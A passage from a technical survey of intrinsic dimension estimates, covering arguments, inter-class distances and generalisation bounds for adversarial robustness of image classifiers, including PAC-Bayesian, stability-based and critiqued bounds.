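Other methods of estimating intrinsic dimension give different values even for simple images. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) applied eight of them to 6,742 MNIST images of the digit 1. Seven gave values between 8 and 15, and the eighth gave 85. *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) used a diffusion model, a type of image generator, and estimated about 97 for the whole of MNIST. Shrinking the images to 12 × 12 pixels lowered the estimate to about 30.

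These dimension estimates may describe different scales. A method based on neighbours measures the data only at the distances between existing images, whereas a diffusion model can pick up much smaller variations. The dimension at the scale of existing distances matters more for predicting how much the next few million images would reduce the distance to the nearest neighbour. At finer scales the dimension could be higher, and adding images could reduce that distance more slowly.

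Neighbour-based estimates can also err in either direction. *IdEst* (2026) reports that two standard estimators fail on points placed evenly along a helix, which has dimension 1. One uses only the ratio T₂/T₁. On an evenly spaced curve, a point's two nearest neighbours are equally far away, so the logarithm of this ratio is zero and the estimate is infinite. For such a curve, the formula above gives about 1.4 with k = 3 and 1.2 with k = 20.

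Noise can cause larger errors. *Measuring the Symmetry--Data Exchange Rate* (2026) tested the same two-neighbour method on 500 noisy points from spheres of known dimension in a 32-dimensional space. The estimates were 2 to 18 times too high, with an estimate of 18.7 where the true dimension was 1. If that sphere is a circle of radius 1, neighbouring points lie about 0.013 apart along it, while noise of 0.05 per coordinate moves each point by about 0.28. The noise, which has 32 dimensions, then mostly determines which points are nearest neighbours.

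Sampling too few points from a high-dimensional set causes the opposite error, an estimate that is too low. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) notes that the number of samples needed for an accurate estimate grows exponentially with the dimension, and treats its own two-neighbour estimates as lower bounds. Even these lower bounds were far higher for the inputs that networks assign to a concept than for natural images of that concept. A network can therefore respond confidently in many directions in which the data hardly vary, and an adversary can use all of them.

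To estimate the dimension of hidden representations, researchers usually pass the training set through the network and apply an estimator to one layer's outputs, as in *Pre-processing and Compression* (2024). Pope and colleagues cite earlier work by Ansuini and colleagues in which the estimated dimension fell in the late layers. Schulte (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, argues from theory and experiments that common estimators do not track the true dimension of representations, and looks for other causes of the published patterns. The spheres in the noise test matched the conditions under which *Measuring the Symmetry--Data Exchange Rate* extracted network activations, and the paper draws no conclusions from its estimates for those activations. The estimates for images are more trustworthy than those for representations, but they are still only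 rough values.

### How many images a covering needs

Suppose the data fill a flat m-dimensional ball of radius R. A ball of radius δ around one training image takes up a fraction (δ/R)^m of the volume, so covering the data requires at least (R/δ)^m images. In practice it takes more, because the balls around random images overlap.

In 13 dimensions, MNIST's 60,000 training images can cover the ball only if δ is at least 0.43R. Covering it with δ = 0.1R would take at least 10¹³ images. The ranges in the table use the estimates for k = 3 and k = 20.

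| Dataset | Training images | Estimated dimension | Smallest δ/R these images could cover | Images needed for δ = R/10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 | 7–13 | 0.21–0.43 | 10⁷–10¹³ |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 13–26 | 0.44–0.66 | 10¹³–10²⁶ |
| ImageNet | 1.2 million | 26–43 | 0.58–0.72 | 10²⁶–10⁴³ |

None of the datasets comes close, and R/10 is still coarse. Ma and Ying's error bound for the FashionMNIST network, even in its improved form, beats a constant prediction only if δ is below 0.075. For MNIST, whose images have the same format, a covering that fine takes at least 6 × 10¹² images in 7 dimensions and 5 × 10²³ in 13 if R is 5, half the length we assumed for a FashionMNIST image.

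Real images do not fill a ball evenly. If most of them cluster in a small part of it, fewer training images are needed to cover most new inputs. The covered condition allows for this by leaving out a share ε₂ of inputs, but the shortfall in training images is too large for moderate clustering to make up.

### Distances between classes

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured how far each image lies from the nearest image with a different label. The distance between two images is the largest difference in any one pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, so we can compare it with the radius of a per-pixel attack. A classifier can be correct at every image and robust up to half the smallest distance between classes. The last column gives that half-distance for the training set as a multiple of the attack radius.

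| Dataset | Usual attack radius | Smallest distance within the training set | Smallest distance from test to training images | Half-distance / attack radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 3.4 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 1.5 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 18 |

The SVHN figure leaves out three of the 73,257 training images, because of a duplicate with conflicting labels and one very noisy picture. Restricted ImageNet, a selection of ImageNet classes, also contains a few such cases. A larger sample can lower the smallest distance between classes but never raise it, so these figures do not prove that the classes are separate in the underlying distributions. But close pairs are rare enough that the test sets contain none.

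For two classes, Yang and colleagues build the robust classifier from

f(x) = (distance from x to class −1, minus distance from x to class 1)/(2r),

where r is half the distance between the classes. At every image, f has the correct sign and a size of at least 1, and its slope is at most 1/r, so the sign cannot change within r. As in the cluster model, this proves only that a robust classifier exists. Building f requires knowing where each class lies, and networks that Yang and colleagues trained for robustness still had large gaps between training and test accuracy.

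The measurements also support one premise of Ma and Ying's theorem, the limit M₂ on the target's slope. The Euclidean distance between two images is at least their largest per-pixel difference, so for any two-class task on CIFAR-10 with labels −1 and 1, some function with a slope of at most 2/0.212 ≈ 9.4 fits every training label. For MNIST the figure is 2.7.

However, separation does not imply covering. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) points out that an image can be far from every other class and also far from the rest of its own. Its nearest training image may then have the wrong label, even though a robust classifier exists.

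### How to obtain a bound below 100%

A test set makes it easy to get a useful bound on ordinary error. With 10,000 test images, the chance that the population error exceeds the measured error by more than about 1.5 percentage points is at most 1%. This holds for the SGD solution itself and for any data distribution, as long as nobody used the test images to choose the network. A bound computed from training data should be about as tight, or at least explain why the error is low.

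PAC-Bayesian bounds often achieve useful values, but for a random network. One chooses a distribution Q₀ over the weights without looking at the n examples used for the bound, then trains a second distribution Q on them. Every prediction uses weights drawn from Q. With probability at least 1 − δ,

kl(training error, population error) ≤ ( KL(Q‖Q₀) + ln(2√n/δ) )/n.

KL(Q‖Q₀) measures how far Q has moved from Q₀, and kl(a, b) = a·ln(a/b) + (1 − a)·ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)) compares two error rates. With n = 15,000, δ = 0.01 and a training error of 40%, the upper bound on population error is 46% if KL(Q‖Q₀) is 100 and 88% if it is 10,000.

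If Q and Q₀ are both Gaussian with a variance of 0.01 for every weight, and their means are a Euclidean distance D apart, then KL(Q‖Q₀) is D²/0.02, which is 100 for D ≈ 1.4. For a given D, the number of weights does not affect the divergence.

### A bound on robust error for random networks

Mustafa, Liznerski and colleagues (2024), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Risk in Stochastic Neural Networks*, apply this bound to robust error. Nobody can compute the worst perturbation exactly for a large network, so they change the classifier by using randomised smoothing, for which *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) proves a tight guarantee against Euclidean attacks. Smoothing adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every input coordinate and picks the class that the network predicts most often. If that class has probability p above ½ under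 the noise, no change to the input shorter than σ·Φ⁻¹(p) can alter the choice, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function.

With σ = 0.5, a probability p of 84% certifies a radius of 0.5, and 97.7% certifies a radius of 1. The procedure estimates p from 10,000 noisy copies of the image. Even if all the copies receive the same label, this shows only that p ≥ 99.93% with 99.9% confidence, which limits the certified radius to 1.6. With σ = 0.25 the limit is 0.8, and in the experiments the bounds became useless from a radius of about 0.7.

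Mustafa and colleagues count a training image as an error unless the smoothed network classifies it correctly and certifies the required radius. They average this count over 300 networks drawn from Q and insert the average into the PAC-Bayesian formula. They use a convolutional network with about 4.8 million weights on MNIST and one with about 41 million on CIFAR-10.

The bounds stayed below 100% for both datasets. Mustafa and colleagues plot them against the attack radius and write that they "barely exceed" the certified error on held-out images. Certified error can itself be higher than the true robust error. Earlier bounds on robust error contain a product of the factors by which each layer can stretch its input. If each of 16 layers can double a length, this product is 65,536.

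The success depends mostly on the choice of Q₀. Mustafa and colleagues trained its mean on 70% of the CIFAR-10 training images and computed the bound from the other 30%, or 15,000 images. Without this training, the CIFAR-10 network did no better than guessing. Because the mean was trained without those 15,000 images, they serve partly as a test set, which helps explain why the bound is close. Computing the bound took about 30 hours on eight A100 graphics processors.

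The formula also differs between the main text and the appendix. One term allows for using only 300 networks instead of all of Q, and it should contain ln(2/δ′)/300, where δ′ is the permitted failure probability of this step. The appendix correctly divides by the number of networks, but the theorem in the main text divides by n. At a training error of 40% and δ′ = 0.01, the correct term adds about 9 percentage points, while the main-text version adds about 1. If the plotted values use n, they are too low to be strict guarantees, although 300 networks drawn from a narrow distribution probably differ much less than the worst case allows.

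### Tracking every possible training run

Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker (2026), in *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds*, keep the trained network deterministic and compute its algorithmic stability by machine. Their method has four steps:

1. During training, it keeps a lower and an upper limit for every parameter. The limits are wide enough to contain every run in which up to k of the n training examples have arbitrary replacements.
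2. For each example in a separate validation set, it computes the range of losses that networks within these limits can have.
3. The average width of these ranges, plus an allowance for the finite validation set, limits the stability for all training sets that differ from the observed one in fewer than k examples.
4. It multiplies the limit for training sets that differ in j examples by e^(−βj), takes the largest result and multiplies it by a correction factor. This gives a bound on the expected generalisation gap.

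The last step is necessary because stability at one training set does not determine the expected gap over all training sets. Replacing one example changes the discounted maximum by a factor of at most e^β, so its value on the observed set can be used to estimate its average. With β = 1/√n and 95% confidence, the correction factor is about 3.9 for every n.

The limits stay finite because training clips the gradients. With a clipping value of 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.05, no parameter can move by more than 0.005 per step, or 1 in 200 steps. But the intervals widen with training time and depth, so the method suits short training of small networks. The networks in the main comparisons had 16 neurons per hidden layer:

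- *Half-moons:* two crescent-shaped classes in the plane, with 25 to 3,200 training points.
- *MNIST:* odd against even digits, with 500 training images reduced to 50 coordinates.
- *ImageNet:* animals against vehicles, with 500 training images and a small network on top of a fixed ResNet-18.
- *Hate speech:* 500 training messages and a small network on top of a fixed language model such as Gemma-4-E2B.

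Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker plot their bounds beside the measured difference in cross-entropy loss. They report bounds orders of magnitude tighter than other strictly valid ones, but still above the measured difference. Part of the excess is unavoidable with this method. With 1,000 validation examples, 100 values of k and 95% confidence at each stage, the allowance in step 3 and the correction factor alone keep the bound at or above 7% of the loss's possible range, even if replacing an example has no effect.

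These figures apply to the clipped training method averaged over training sets, not to any one network. A second formula covers the observed network, but for n = 500 it multiplies by about 56 the largest change in loss that replacing the whole training set could cause. It is therefore vacuous unless the training data barely affect the network. Neither formula bounds robust error.

In the half-moons experiment, averaging over validation examples gave much better bounds than uniform stability, which takes the worst case over all inputs. This is because the input with the largest possible loss change lay far from the data.

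### A claimed bound for unaltered networks

In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, Than and Phan (2025) claim a bound for the trained network itself. They divide the input space into regions, count the training examples in each, and add a term based on these counts to the training error. For 30 ImageNet networks with up to 600 million parameters, they report error bounds below 1. One large vision transformer had a validation error of 0.2 and a bound of 0.3.

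The theorem cannot hold as stated, because it adds the same term to the training error of every network. With 1.2 million examples spread evenly over 200 regions, that term can be as low as 0.24 at 90% confidence. A model that memorises every training image and answers wrongly everywhere else has a training error of 0, so the bound would limit its population error to 0.24, but for continuous data that error is 1. The proof appears to fail where it fixes the trained model and still treats the training set as a fresh random sample. The value of 0.3 is therefore not a guarantee, although it happens to be above the measured error.

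### Which bounds have numerical values

Of the bounds in the table, only Mustafa and colleagues' bound has a published non-vacuous value for the robust error of trained networks, and it applies to random, smoothed networks. The evidence for several of the other bounds consists of trends.

| Bound | Evidence from trained networks | What the bound covers |
|---|---|---|
| Ma and Ying | No published value. Parameter and input gradients correlate, and a rough estimate for FashionMNIST is vacuous | An exact fit at which SGD is linearly stable |
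| Liang and colleagues | Only the rate at which error falls with n | Stable networks under full-batch gradient descent |
| Xiao and colleagues | Only trends in robust accuracy with attack radius and training time | SGD with adversarial training |
| Hardt and colleagues | Computed by Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker. The strict version is far above the measured gap | SGD, averaged over training sets |
| Kuzborskij and Lampert | Computed, but outside the theorem's conditions on MNIST. A numerical approximation in the 2026 tests often fell below the true gap | One pass of SGD, averaged over training sets |
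| Mustafa and colleagues | Computed. Slightly above certified test error on MNIST and CIFAR-10 | Random, smoothed networks |
| Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker | Computed. Above the measured gap on small tasks | Training with clipped gradients, averaged over training sets |
| Than and Phan | Computed. 0.3 for a measured error of 0.2, but the theorem has a counterexample | Any trained network, according to the claim |
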